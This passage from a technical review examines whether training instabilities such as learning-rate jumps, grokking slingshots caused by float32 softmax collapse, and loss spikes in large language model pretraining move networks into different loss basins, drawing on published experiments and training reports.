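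Gotmare and colleagues then found a way around the barrier, along a path with one bend between the weights at epochs 70 and 150. The training loss at the bend was lower than at epoch 150. This suggests that the two points share a valley, in the sense used here, even though the barrier on the straight line puts them in different basins. Neither point was strictly a local minimum. Gotmare and colleagues concluded that restarts do move the network over barriers, but that their results don't support the claim that it converges to and escapes from several local minima.

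This 2018 measurement is still useful because it covers both the straight line and a curved path. The same test on the ResNet-18 that jumped after a rise in learning rate would show whether it had moved to a different valley or only along the same one.

### Barriers in ordinary training

*A Walk with SGD* (Xing, Arpit and colleagues, 2018) provides a baseline from ordinary training. It measured the loss along the line between the weights before and after single SGD steps. For most of training, the loss dipped in the middle of this line, which supports the picture of SGD bouncing from one wall of a valley to the other. However, the weights can still drift a long way over thousands of such steps.

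In *Beyond Perplexity*, Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) looked at longer intervals in language models with 60, 130 and 350 million parameters. They trained each model in the usual way and with five memory-saving methods, and measured the barrier in validation loss between consecutive checkpoints, such as steps 1,000 and 2,000. With every method, the barriers shrank as training went on.

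Their formula exaggerates this trend. It subtracts the unweighted average of the two end losses, so it counts half of any steady fall in loss along the line as a barrier. Because loss falls fastest early in training, the measured barriers would shrink over time even if no line had a hump.

The barriers were higher for two of the methods, CoLA and ReLoRA. ReLoRA periodically merges a set of small added matrices into the main weights and resets them, which could disturb training, but CoLA has no such resets, so resets can't explain the higher barriers in both methods. Shivagunde and colleagues trained only one model per method and size and did not relate the barriers to loss spikes. Their results suggest that ordinary pretraining settles down, but can't show how a spike affects it.

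By contrast, the barriers between models trained by different methods were large, at roughly 2 to 8, and grew throughout training. Differences in neuron order may explain some of this, since Shivagunde and colleagues converted the models to a common format and interpolated between them without first aligning their neurons.

A more indirect measure counts how often training appears to jump between basins. In *Unveiling Multi-regime Patterns in SciML*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether repeated jumps explain why networks that learn to solve physical equations are hard to train. These networks made fewer jumps than a ResNet-18, especially on harder equations, so Wang and colleagues consider poorly conditioned landscapes a more likely cause of the difficulty.

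This result provides little evidence about whether instabilities cause jumps. Wang and colleagues trained the ResNet-18 with SGD, but their standard optimizer for the physics networks was L-BFGS, which is much less likely to overshoot because it uses the whole training set and searches for a suitable step length. A lower count might therefore be due to the optimizer rather than the landscape. A count of jumps also doesn't show how high the barriers were or whether the function changed.

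The physics networks have the kind of minima that should be easiest to identify as separate. Their largest curvatures exceeded 1,000, compared with about 10 for the ResNet-18, and they lacked its many nearly flat directions. Their minima are closer to the one in Mohtashami and colleagues' theorem, which is steep in every direction. But the theorem requires a step long enough to escape the minimum, and L-BFGS is designed to avoid such steps.

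### The same disturbance at different times

*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, October 2026) reports an experiment with much better controls. The experiment used three small tasks on which networks fit the training data long before they generalize. At many points during this delay, Lin and Wang saved the complete training state, changed the weight decay for 500 epochs, and then restored it. The control was the original run, which continued from the same state without the change.

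They compared the two networks when each first reached 95% test accuracy. They measured test loss at 51 points along the line between them and subtracted the interpolated value. None of the networks used batch normalization, so there were no stored averages to correct. They did not match neurons, because the networks shared their history up to the change. The main analysis covered 70 original runs and 239,260 altered copies.

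In the first task, the network judges whether two numbers have the same parity (both even or both odd). One run fitted its training data by epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy around epoch 9,600. Changing the weight decay early in this interval led to solutions separated from the control by a barrier. The barrier fell rapidly towards zero for changes made after about epoch 5,000 to 5,500, though stronger changes left larger barriers. Test accuracy was still at chance at that point, so the basin the network would end up in seems to have been determined about 4,000 epochs before it generalized.

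The barriers also fell over time in the other two tasks, and in modular addition they were low well before the end of the delay. This broadly matches Frankle and colleagues' finding that copies made late enough stay connected. Their ResNet-20 became stable after 3% of training, whereas the network in the first task was still sensitive after it had fitted all its training data. An instability soon after that point could therefore affect which basin a grokking network reaches.

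A later change might produce a smaller barrier only because the copies have less time to drift apart. Lin and Wang checked this in three runs by comparing changes made only 500 epochs apart and following both groups of copies for several thousand epochs. In a two-dimensional projection, the copies changed earlier turned away from the control, while those changed later moved in nearly the same directions as it did. So having less time left is unlikely to be the main reason for the smaller barrier.

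The changes were mild compared with a loss spike. In the first task, the largest change raised the weight decay from 5.0 to 5.25 or lowered it to 4.75. With a learning rate of 0.001, the increase alone would shrink the weights by about 12% over 500 epochs if the gradient did not counteract it. The result therefore shows that small disturbances stop redirecting the network, but it does not rule out that a violent one still could.

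The results also come from a selected set of networks. For the first task, Lin and Wang used 30 of 1,000 runs, because few had a long delay followed by a sharp improvement. Some altered copies never reached 95% accuracy, so their barriers were not measured. These may include copies that the change moved farthest. But modular addition needed no selection of runs, and its results were particularly consistent.

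Even when the barrier was close to zero, the disturbance affected how soon the network generalized, with stronger weight decay making it happen earlier and weaker weight decay making it happen later. Lin and Wang interpret this as faster or slower movement along a connected region. A disturbance can therefore visibly affect test accuracy without moving the network to a different basin.

### How far the results agree

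| Study | Setting | Trigger | Measure | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadrtdinov and colleagues | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, fixed weight length | Learning rate raised after convergence | Error barrier and angle | Copy continued at a low rate | High barrier, large angle |
| Sadrtdinov and colleagues | The same network, first trained in 2A | Learning rate lowered | Error barrier and angle | Copies at different low rates | Connected, small angle |
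| Lobacheva and colleagues | Image classifiers with batch normalization | Repeated spikes as weights shrink | Cosine similarity and ensemble error | Checkpoints within a cycle, and an independent network | Weights and predictions change after each spike |
| Gotmare and colleagues | VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 | Learning-rate restarts | Training loss on a line and a bent path | Run without restarts | Barrier on the line, low-loss path around it |
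| Lin and Wang | Small grokking networks | Temporary change in weight decay | Test-loss barrier | Unaltered run from the same state | Barriers shrink towards zero for later changes |
| Shivagunde and colleagues | Language models, 60 to 350 million parameters | None | Validation-loss barrier between checkpoints | None | Barriers shrink during training |
| Wang and colleagues | Physics networks | None | Count of basin jumps | ResNet-18 | Fewer jumps than in the ResNet-18 |

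Two separate groups, Gotmare and colleagues in 2018 and Sadrtdinov and colleagues in 2024, found that a large rise in the learning rate can put a barrier between the old and new weights. Lin and Wang found the same pattern of growing commitment as Frankle and colleagues, in a very different setting. The growing difference between cycles has less independent support. Lobacheva and colleagues found it in more than one architecture and dataset, but Sadrtdinov and colleagues, whose team overlaps with theirs, tested a different kind of disturbance.

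Whether there is a barrier also depends on whether the loss is measured on training data or on new data. On the plane that Gotmare and colleagues mapped, the region between epochs 70 and 150 had a higher training loss than either end but a lower validation loss. In 2B, Sadrtdinov and colleagues found barriers in training error but mostly none in test error, possibly because one end already had a high test error. In a task where Lin and Wang used a penalty on the absolute size of the weights instead of weight decay, early changes to the penalty produced barriers in training loss, but the test-loss barrier stayed close to zero for most of the run. A barrier in training loss can therefore separate two networks even when every network on the line between them does about as well on new inputs.

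One explanation for the different outcomes is that a network can settle in a different basin once its loss climbs back to a level typical of early training. This would fit the cycles under weight decay, where the network has to fit its data again after every spike, and the difference between 2A and 2B, where copies separate only when the first phase leaves the loss high. It would also explain why mild changes late in a grokking run have so little effect on the barrier. But these experiments did not vary the height of a spike independently of the learning rate or the training that followed. Height alone is not enough, since the loss of the two-weight network rose above the ridge and the weights still returned to their original valley.

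## Do slingshots cause the late generalization that accompanies them?

When a network changes its solution right after an instability, the instability may not be the cause. The change might have happened anyway, or something else might have caused both. Slingshots are a good test case because researchers can now switch them off while leaving most of the training run unchanged.

### The link between slingshots and grokking

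Thilak and colleagues' main example is the division transformer mentioned earlier, which has two layers and about 450,000 weights. They trained it on division modulo 97 with Adam, at a learning rate of 0.001 and without weight decay. The features (the outputs of the transformer's layers) hardly changed from step to step while the last layer's weights grew, but they changed rapidly when the growth stopped and the loss spiked. Accuracy on held-out problems tended to jump at the same moments.

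One test of the connection varied ε, the small constant in Adam's denominator. Smaller values produced more slingshots and earlier grokking. With ε = 10⁻⁵ there were no slingshots, and the network showed no sign of generalizing after 500,000 steps. Every run that grokked also had slingshots. The same pattern held for other arithmetic tasks, although some runs had slingshots and never grokked. SGD with momentum produced neither slingshots nor grokking, even in 1.5 million steps.

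However, a larger ε also shortens Adam's steps once the gradients are small. With a steady gradient of 10⁻⁸, a step is half its full length at ε = 10⁻⁸ but only 0.1% of it at 10⁻⁵. The run without slingshots may have failed to grok because its weights had almost stopped changing. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, that too large an ε can end learning on such tasks.

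Thilak and colleagues suggest that the last layer's weights grow until the curvature of the loss is large enough to push the network's weights into a different region. In support, they found that the curvature in the direction of Adam's update peaked briefly at each spike. They also measured how far the layers below the last one turned from their initial direction, using 1 minus the cosine similarity. This distance grew in runs with Adam's ε at 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁷, which had slingshots, and stayed low in runs with ε at 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴, which had none.

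This evidence has the same weakness as the test of grokking, because a network that takes tiny steps stays close to its starting direction with or without slingshots. Ending far from the start also doesn't show that any single spike moved the weights to a new region.

### How rounding removes a gradient

Later work traces slingshots to the way computers calculate the loss. A classifier's last layer has one row of weights for each class, and multiplying a row by the features gives that class's score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

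p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

The cross-entropy loss is −ln p, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the logit of class k is p_k for a wrong class and p_k − 1 for the correct class. Since the probabilities add up to 1, these gradients add up to zero.

Rounding can break this rule. Float32, the standard number format for calculating the loss, stores about seven significant digits. The next number it can represent after 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³, or about 1.00000012, so adding less than half of 2⁻²³ to 1 still gives 1. Close to zero, float32 can represent far smaller differences.

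The margin m measures how far the correct logit leads the others:

m = z_correct − ln Σ e^(z_j), summed over the wrong classes.

Standard software first subtracts the largest logit from all the logits to prevent overflow. If the correct logit is the largest, the denominator of the softmax becomes 1 + e^(−m). Once m exceeds about 16.6, float32 rounds this to exactly 1. The computed probability of the correct class is then also 1, so its gradient and the loss are exactly zero. The wrong classes keep their small gradients, because computing them doesn't depend on adding a tiny number to 1. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

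Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, give an example with three classes and logits of 9, −9 and −9, where the first class is correct. The margin is 17.3, just above the threshold, and the gradients are:

| | Correct class | Each wrong class | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | −3.05 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| Standard float32 calculation | 0 | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.05 × 10⁻⁸ |

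The threshold depends on the number format. It is about 5.5 in bf16, a shorter format common in large-scale training, and about 36.7 in float64, which has twice as many bits as float32.

Networks reach such margins because they keep lowering the loss after they have fitted the training data. At that point, scaling up all the logits reduces the loss without changing any prediction. Prieto and colleagues found that late updates pointed largely in the direction that scales the logits, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers.

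They also found that softmax collapse stops learning. They trained a small network on addition modulo 113 without weight decay and calculated the softmax at different precisions. Test accuracy stopped improving when collapse set in, which happened earlier in float32 than in float64. In another run that was on course to generalize, they removed the gradients of the correct classes at epoch 6,000, and learning stopped then too.

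### From a lost gradient to a loss spike

In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that the same rounding error starts the slingshot. Under exact gradient descent, the gradients on the last layer's rows cancel out, so the average row never changes. After softmax collapse they no longer cancel, and the average row begins to drift.

Let W̄ be the average row, h̄ the average feature vector, K the number of classes, and r the total probability that the network gives to wrong answers. If all examples have collapsed and the features can move freely, gradient descent with learning rate η gives

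W̄_new = W̄ − (ηr/K) h̄

h̄_new = h̄ − ηr W̄.

Each step moves each average in the direction opposite to the other. From the two equations, one step multiplies h̄ − √K W̄ by 1 + ηr/√K and multiplies h̄ + √K W̄ by 1 − ηr/√K. The difference therefore grows exponentially while the sum shrinks toward zero, so the two averages come to point in opposite directions and keep getting longer. Liu and colleagues call this numerical feature inflation. In their experiments, the cosine similarity between the two averages approached −1, as the equations predict.

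The loop is far too slow at an ordinary learning rate. With η = 0.001, r = 3 × 10⁻⁸ and 97 classes, the averages would need more than 200 billion steps to double. But when gradients are very small, Adam's effective learning rate can approach η/ε, which is 100,000 if ε = 10⁻⁸. At that rate, doubling takes about 2,300 steps. This may be why Thilak and colleagues saw slingshots with Adam but not with SGD.

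The growth doesn't raise the loss immediately. The network assigns more probability to wrong answers for examples closer to the boundary between classes, so their features move faster in the shared direction, and features within a class spread apart. Eventually the margin of some example falls below the threshold, and the gradient of its correct class suddenly returns.

By then, Adam's second-moment estimate has shrunk. Liu and colleagues estimate the resulting step for β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, starting from a typical gradient of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and a returning gradient of 1.19 × 10⁻⁷:

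m_new = 0.9 × 3 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 1.46 × 10⁻⁸

√v_new ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁸

Here m is Adam's average gradient, not the margin. With η = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸, the step is about 0.0004. In the last layer, they measured steps of about 0.00001 before a spike and many steps of almost exactly ±0.0004 at the spike.

A step of 0.0004 is long compared with those in the quiet phase, but it is less than half of η, the usual length of an Adam step. So the damage must also depend on how sensitive the network has become and on so many weights moving by the same amount at once. Liu and colleagues found that the loss rose to the level of random guessing. After the spike, the average feature vector and the logits shrank back to about their earlier size, and the cycle could start again.

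Slingshots appeared in a range of networks. On CIFAR-10, all 20 runs across four architectures had them, but a ResNet-18 did not, because r fell too quickly for the exponential growth to take hold.

The proof behind this account assumes plain gradient descent and nearly identical features for all examples of a class. Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, so its steps may not add up to zero even when the gradients do. Experiments that remove one part of the proposed causal chain provide better evidence than the proof.

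### Training without the spikes

The slingshots disappeared when Liu and colleagues kept the weights in float32 and calculated only the logits and the loss in float64. The slingshots also disappeared when the researchers kept the loss in float32 but subtracted the average gradient from each logit's gradient, which makes the gradients add up to zero again. Batch normalization, which removes the average feature vector, had the same effect when placed directly before the last layer.

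In a narrow network, the loss spiked both early and late in training. Using float64 removed only the late spikes. The early ones came while the sharpness was still high, and Liu and colleagues attribute them to the edge of stability. A single run can therefore have two unrelated instabilities that look much alike on a loss curve.

In another test, the researchers switched from Adam to gradient descent with a learning rate of 100,000 once the training loss had reached exactly zero. The spike came at about the same epoch as under Adam, but the network never recovered. So long steps are enough to start a slingshot, and training can continue under Adam because Adam shortens the steps again. Thilak and colleagues also saw slingshots in a small network with β₁ and β₂ both set to zero, where Adam keeps no memory of past gradients.

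Liu and colleagues do not report test accuracy for the float64 run, so it can't show whether grokking survives without slingshots. Prieto and colleagues' StableMax loss gives better evidence on this. It replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that changes more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x is at least 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x is below 0.

For logits of 9, −9 and −9, the values are 10, 0.1 and 0.1, so the correct class gets a probability of 98%. A collapse in float32 would require logits of about 5,800, −5,800 and −5,800. With this loss and no weight decay, a small network grokked addition modulo 113 after training on 40% of the possible problems. Under the ordinary loss, the same network stayed at chance on the test set.

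StableMax changes what the network optimizes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the rounding error. Barron and colleagues' correction does, because it leaves the loss mathematically unchanged. They calculate the loss as ln(1 + e^(−m)) with a standard function that stays accurate when e^(−m) is tiny. The gradient of the correct class is then

−e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m)).

Even if the denominator rounds to 1, the numerator survives.

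They tested this on a one-layer transformer trained with weight decay to learn addition modulo 31 from half of the possible problems. The ordinary loss produced repeated slingshots and an average test accuracy of 94% across five random seeds, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The corrected loss produced no slingshots, and with every seed the model grokked earlier and reached 100% test accuracy.

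| Loss calculation | Test accuracy, ε = 10⁻⁸ | Test accuracy, ε = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, float32 | 94.3% | 96.4% |
| Corrected, float32 | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Ordinary, float64 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Gradients forced to add up to zero, float32 | 97.9% | 48.9% |
| StableMax, float32 | 97.3% | 95.6% |

The results with the corrected loss and with float64 agree, which supports the rounding explanation because the two methods remove the same error in different ways. Their gap from the ordinary loss is modest compared with the variation between seeds, but there is no sign in these runs that the network needs slingshots to generalize.

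The low score of 48.9% shows that a method can remove slingshots and still harm learning. Liu and colleagues' subtraction makes the gradients add up to zero, but it doesn't restore the lost information. In the three-class example, it gives the correct class a gradient of −1.02 × 10⁻⁸, a third of the true value. With 31 classes, it would give only 1/31 of the true value. If a network generalizes badly after its slingshots are removed, the cause may be the removal method rather than the lack of slingshots.

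Without weight decay, a spike can be much more harmful. Barron and colleagues trained a two-layer network without layer normalization to calculate a² + b² modulo 97. The ordinary and corrected versions improved together until test accuracy reached 61%. At about step 1,250, the margin reached the float32 threshold, and a spike cut the ordinary version's test accuracy to 23%. The corrected version kept improving and reached 85%. On a³ + b, a spike cut the ordinary version's accuracy from 60% to 21%.

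The two versions behave almost identically up to the threshold, so this is close to a controlled experiment. But Barron and colleagues used ε = 10⁻¹⁶ here, far below the usual 10⁻⁸. Such a small ε lets Adam take long steps even when gradients are almost zero, so the harm may be smaller at ordinary settings.

### Grokking in the original setting

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Barron and colleagues repeated the original division experiment with only the rounding error corrected. Liu and colleagues' division transformer had no layer normalization and used β₂ = 0.999 instead of 0.98, and Barron and colleagues tested addition and polynomials. The closest evidence comes from Thilak and colleagues' own attempts to stabilize training.

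In one of these, they rescaled the features entering the last layer and each row of that layer's weights to length 1, so each logit was a cosine similarity divided by a constant τ. With τ = 0.25, the transformer trained on division showed no visible instability, and its test accuracy still rose late in training, so it grokked without slingshots. A transformer trained on multiplication also reached almost perfect test accuracy.

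The softmax explanation fits this result well. At τ = 0.25, every logit lies between −4 and 4, so the correct one can lead any other by at most 8, about half the lead that softmax collapse requires in float32. However, at the same setting, a transformer trained on subtraction became unstable very late in training, and float32 softmax collapse can't explain that.

Weight decay also led to good generalization on division, much sooner than in the original run. The slingshot cycle disappeared as weight decay got stronger, though the loss still had unstable periods. Prieto and colleagues say that Nanda and colleagues had already shown that grokking doesn't require slingshots, and that slingshots can disappear in float64.

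*Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) reports that a milder intervention, capping the length of the gradient, made the spikes smaller and delayed generalization but didn't prevent it. Lowering the learning rate had a similar effect. The delay could mean that large spikes speed up grokking, but both changes may also slow ordinary learning.

Slingshots are therefore not necessary for grokking, even on the task where the link first seemed strongest. They may still matter in an unregularized float32 run with the ordinary loss, where softmax collapse can stop learning.

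### When a spike could help

Liu and colleagues found that slingshots coincided closely with generalization. In their modular division task, test accuracy rose in steps, one at each spike, until it reached 100%. Thilak and colleagues found a weaker association in vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. The best test accuracy usually came after slingshots had begun, but with some settings it came before. Later checkpoints have also had more training, so their higher accuracy may not be due to the spikes.

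The online post *the slingshot helps with learning* argues that slingshots help networks with one hidden layer learn sparse parity, a task in which the answer depends on whether a few chosen bits contain an even or odd number of ones. Slingshots also occur in this setting with hinge loss, which is exactly zero once an example's margin is large enough. With that loss, gradients can vanish and return without rounding error, so softmax collapse may be only one way to start a slingshot.

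Prieto and colleagues suggest that slingshots help because they prevent complete softmax collapse. On this account, rounding error stops the network from learning, and the spike then moves the network back to where its gradients are usable. A spike could be very useful to a network stuck in this way, but a network trained with a corrected loss would not get stuck like this.

The stepwise gains also have an explanation in which the spike doesn't contribute to them. While nearly all examples are in collapse, the network gets no gradient from the correct answers, which would explain why its features hardly change. When these gradients return, they cause an overlong step and also let the features change again. Test accuracy would then rise at the same time as the spike because the returning gradients cause both. Barron and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their correction keeps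 the gradients and removes the spikes, and the networks generalize at least as well.

Barron and colleagues propose that a spike might also help training settle by making the weights longer, which would accidentally act like a lower learning rate. In a network with layer normalization before its last layer, such as Thilak and colleagues' transformer, lengthening the weights in the earlier layers doesn't change the output, but it makes the direction of those weights change less at each step. The same is true of Lobacheva and colleagues' networks with batch normalization.

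The proposal is plausible but has little direct support. Barron and colleagues compared networks with and without slingshots on addition and on polynomials, and neither comparison used layer normalization. Liu and colleagues also turned off layer normalization in their main runs without regularization, so this kind of accidental learning-rate decay probably doesn't explain the steps they saw in test accuracy.

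Liu and colleagues have another interpretation, in which each spike disturbs the weights and training then resumes in a region that may be flatter and generalize better. They didn't compare the curvature before and after a spike to test this. They also didn't continue a copy of the run from just before a spike with the loss corrected, which would show how much test accuracy would have risen without the spike.

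On this evidence, a slingshot can help a network that has stopped learning because of softmax collapse, and perhaps one whose learning rate is too high. In Barron and colleagues' comparisons, slingshots showed no benefit over calculating the loss correctly, and the spikes did serious harm in the polynomial tasks.

### Crossing a barrier

None of these experiments measured the loss at points between the settled weights before and after a slingshot. "Flinging" is therefore still a hypothesis, as is Liu and colleagues' idea that the weights reach a new region. The features change rapidly at a spike, but they could do so while the weights move along a low-loss valley.

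The height of the spikes makes it more plausible that the network crosses into a different basin. If the loss returns to the level of random guessing, the network has to fit its training data again, much as it did in the cycles under weight decay and batch normalization. Mild changes to weight decay stopped redirecting grokking networks later in training, but we can infer little from this about a disruption as large as these spikes. A network could still return to its old basin if most of its weights have barely moved.

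Test accuracy can't settle this either. Addition modulo 31 has only 961 possible inputs, and each is in either the training set or the test set. Two networks that answer every problem in both sets correctly therefore give the same answer to every input, whether or not a barrier separates them.

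## Does a language model come out of a loss spike a different model?

Nearly all the experiments so far used networks far smaller than large language models, and it isn't clear that their results carry over. A slingshot through softmax collapse requires a network that assigns its answers a probability of almost 1, whereas a language model's loss stays well above zero throughout pretraining. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) reports that Liu and colleagues also examined GPT training and found abnormal growth of the logits but no slingshots.

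The edge of stability at least appears in transformers. Farid trained a small one with gradient descent and found several curvatures 5% to 14% above the threshold of 2/η, while the curvature along the step equaled 2/η. But the experiment ran on a laptop and did not use Adam.

Repeating a large training run just to see how a spike affected the model would be extremely expensive, so most of the evidence comes from the records of teams who were trying to get rid of their spikes.

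### PaLM, OPT-175B and GLM-130B

*COPUS* reports that PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, had roughly 20 loss spikes. Chowdhery and colleagues got past them by returning to an earlier checkpoint and skipping batches. The skipped batches caused no spike when replayed from a different checkpoint.

*OPT* (2022), Meta's paper on a 175-billion-parameter model, describes a different remedy. When the loss diverged, the team lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. They picked checkpoints where the loss scalar, a factor that keeps small gradients from being lost to rounding, was at least 1. They also required that the size of the network's internal activations fall after that point instead of growing without limit. Early in training, they lowered the cap on the gradient's length from 1.0 to 0.3 as well.

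*GLM-130B* (2022) found that loss spikes became more frequent as its bilingual model trained. It traced the spikes to the embedding layer, which turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector. Early in training, this layer's gradient was often several orders of magnitude larger than those of other layers. Shrinking it stabilized training. The final run still diverged three times at a late stage, and shrinking the gradient further helped.

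One team changed the data, another the learning rate, and a third the gradient of a single layer. All three got their runs going again, so we can't infer the cause of a spike from a remedy that works. A team that goes back to an earlier checkpoint also can't tell what the spike would have done to the model, because it throws away the weights that went through the spike.

### How often spikes happen, and when

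More recent reports count spikes systematically. *K2-V2* (2025) introduced a detector that *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a later family of six open models, also uses. It compares the loss at each step with the median over a trailing window that covers 1% of the run:

z = (loss − median) / (1.4826 × MAD).

MAD is the median distance of the losses in the window from their median, so z measures how far the loss is above its recent level, in units of its typical fluctuation. A spike begins when z exceeds 5 and ends when z has stayed below 2 for three steps. In one example from the largest model, the loss jumped for a single step from 0.89 to 1.07, about 15 times the typical fluctuation. A typical fluctuation was therefore about 0.012, and the detector would have flagged any loss more than about 0.06 above the median.

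The *K2-Horizon* team applied this to all their pretraining runs, including the branches they abandoned to return to an earlier checkpoint. A rollback here means going back more than 250 steps, the usual distance between checkpoints. The 375-billion-parameter model has two rows because the team changed its training data partway through.

| Model | Steps | Spikes in the final run | Spikes on abandoned branches | Share of spikes in the first 40% | Rollbacks |
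|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 91% | 3 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 46% | 1 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43% | 43 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 52% | 13 |
| 36B, sparse | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 67% | 5 |
| 375B, sparse, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 49% | 29 |
| 375B, sparse, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 62% | 11 |

The largest model was the least stable, but size otherwise predicted stability poorly. The 7B and 32B models trained on the same batches in the same order, yet the 7B model had about four times as many spikes in its final run. This is further evidence that the text alone doesn't determine when a spike happens. The two models differed in learning rate as well as size, so the comparison doesn't show what else determines the timing.

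A lagging second-moment estimate probably can't explain these spikes on its own. All six models used β₂ = 0.95, and at that setting the lag lengthens Adam's steps by at most about 10%, as the earlier example showed.

Spikes also came later in K2-Horizon's final runs, where only about half fell in the first 40% of training, compared with the vast majority in K2-V2. The team suspects this is because they held the learning rate at its peak throughout pretraining for every model except the smallest, the 0.9B. That model's learning rate decayed, as K2-V2's did, and 91% of its spikes came early. The team's guess is reasonable, although the 0.9B model differs from the others in more than its learning rate schedule.

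The timing matters because Frankle and colleagues' image classifiers were mostly settled in a basin by 20% of training. If language models settle at a similar point, which nobody has established at this scale, many of these spikes came later and would have had to move the model out of its basin to lead to a different solution.

Large models don't need spikes to train well. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a sparse model with 11 billion active parameters, shows the unsmoothed loss at every step except at the very start, with only one isolated spike in the whole run.

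### Rollbacks remove the worst cases

In the first phase of the 375B model, 69% of the spikes, including some of the most severe, occurred on branches that the team later abandoned. In one of these, the loss began to rise at step 84,114, climbed from about 0.9 to 5.4, and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. It was still above its old level when the branch ended at step 84,547. The team resumed from step 82,001, and the replay passed through the same steps without trouble. Because the first branch stopped 433 steps after the spike began, it is impossible to tell whether it would have recovered or what kind of model it would have become.

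Part of this selection is automatic. Every half hour, a monitor checks for ten consecutive steps with a loss above 0.97, at least one of them above 1.2. If it finds them, it restarts the run from before the first of them. The spikes left in the final model's history are therefore mostly short or mild ones, and half of those in phase 1 lasted four steps or fewer. The finished run alone can't show that spikes are harmless, because the team had already removed many that might have done harm.

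K2-V2's team made a similar choice, training through a narrow spike but rolling back after a cluster of wide ones. *Every FLOP Counts* describes a system that intervenes even earlier. When it detects a spike, it skips the update and returns the data to a later batch, and if the spike persists, it lowers the learning rate. Because the weights never take the skipped step, there is no post-spike model to compare with the one before it.

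### Replaying and skipping batches

Rollbacks provide useful evidence because they run the same stretch of training twice. In phase 1 of the K2-Horizon flagship, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. The team restarted ten times from step 199,500. Six of those attempts reached step 199,538, and five of the six spiked there or within four steps. When the team went back to step 196,000 instead, training passed the steps where it had spiked without spiking again, as did four later restarts from the new run's checkpoint at step 199,500.

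The repeated timing suggests that every attempt used the same batches. If so, the same data caused spikes with one version of the weights and optimizer state but not with another, which agrees with the PaLM replay. The two versions may not have been very different, since they shared all their training history up to step 196,000.

New spikes appeared after the rollback, however, near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. More than forty restarts from step 200,500 failed to get the run past the last spike, but a rollback to step 200,000 succeeded.

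Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in a controlled setting, where they trained a 162-million-parameter language model at a learning rate high enough to produce spikes. Whenever the loss on a batch was more than 7 standard deviations from its recent values, they skipped the batch and restored the optimizer to one of its previous two states. The spikes came back soon afterwards. They conclude that the instability lies in the weights and the optimizer state, and that the batch only triggers the spike. This is compatible with PaLM's training run, in which skipping batches prevented each spike from recurring at the same point, but about 20 spikes still occurred over the whole run.

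The catapult mechanism would also predict that another spike will follow a skipped one. If a spike normally ends by lowering the curvature, undoing it leaves the curvature as high as before, and the next unfavourable batch can set off another spike. This is speculative for language models. Testing it would require measuring the curvature before and after a spike that was left to finish.

### A spike may involve very few tokens

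The height of a spike is also a poor measure of how much of the model has changed. Chen and colleagues found that during fast spikes, the kind that recover, a few tokens had losses above 100. Leaving out as little as 0.2% of the tokens removed the major spikes. If 0.2% of the tokens each have a loss of 100, they add 0.2 to the average loss, which would look like a clear spike on the K2-Horizon curve.

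In the most extreme case, the context ended in "Command" and the correct next token was "ery", to complete "Commandery". The model gave nearly all its probability to "ible", for a loss of 610. Replacing "Command" with a comma, with the rest of the context unchanged, reduced the loss to 12.7. That is still very high, but "ery" is unlikely after a comma anyway, so the logits are more informative than the loss. Their standard deviation fell from 122 to 6.9, and 6.9 is normal for this model outside a spike. So even at the peak of the spike, the model behaved fairly normally in an almost identical context.

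In the slingshots of Liu and colleagues, by contrast, the loss rose to the level of random guessing and the network had to fit its data again. If a spike leaves most predictions unchanged, the network has less to relearn and perhaps less opportunity to reach a different solution.

Omitting the worst tokens throughout training also made the model converge to a higher training loss. The omitted tokens may have contained something worth learning, so this result doesn't show that spikes are useful.

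Whether a model has fast spikes can depend on a small detail of its architecture, which is whether its normalization layers have adjustable gains. These layers rescale the activations, and the gains let the model learn how large each activation should be. Chen and colleagues trained five pairs of models. The two models in each pair shared a random seed and all other settings, but only one had gains. Fast spikes occurred in all five models without gains and in none of the models with them. Each pair therefore provides a run with fast spikes and a run without, but any later difference between the two could come from the gains rather than the spikes.

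### Failures that arrive late and don't recover

With the gains in place, Chen and colleagues still saw a slower kind of failure, which they call a time-bomb spike. They trained two models with 404 million parameters at different learning rates on 96 billion tokens, about twelve times the amount usually considered the best use of computing power for that size. The two loss curves were nearly identical for most of training. Then the loss of the model with the higher learning rate began to rise and never came back down.

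The cause lies in the last layer, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. As in the slingshot networks, the exact gradients on these rows sum to zero, but Adam's steps may not, because its √v is smaller for rare tokens. The average row therefore drifts even without rounding errors in the gradients. In theory this is harmless, because moving every row by the same amount adds the same number to every logit, and the softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

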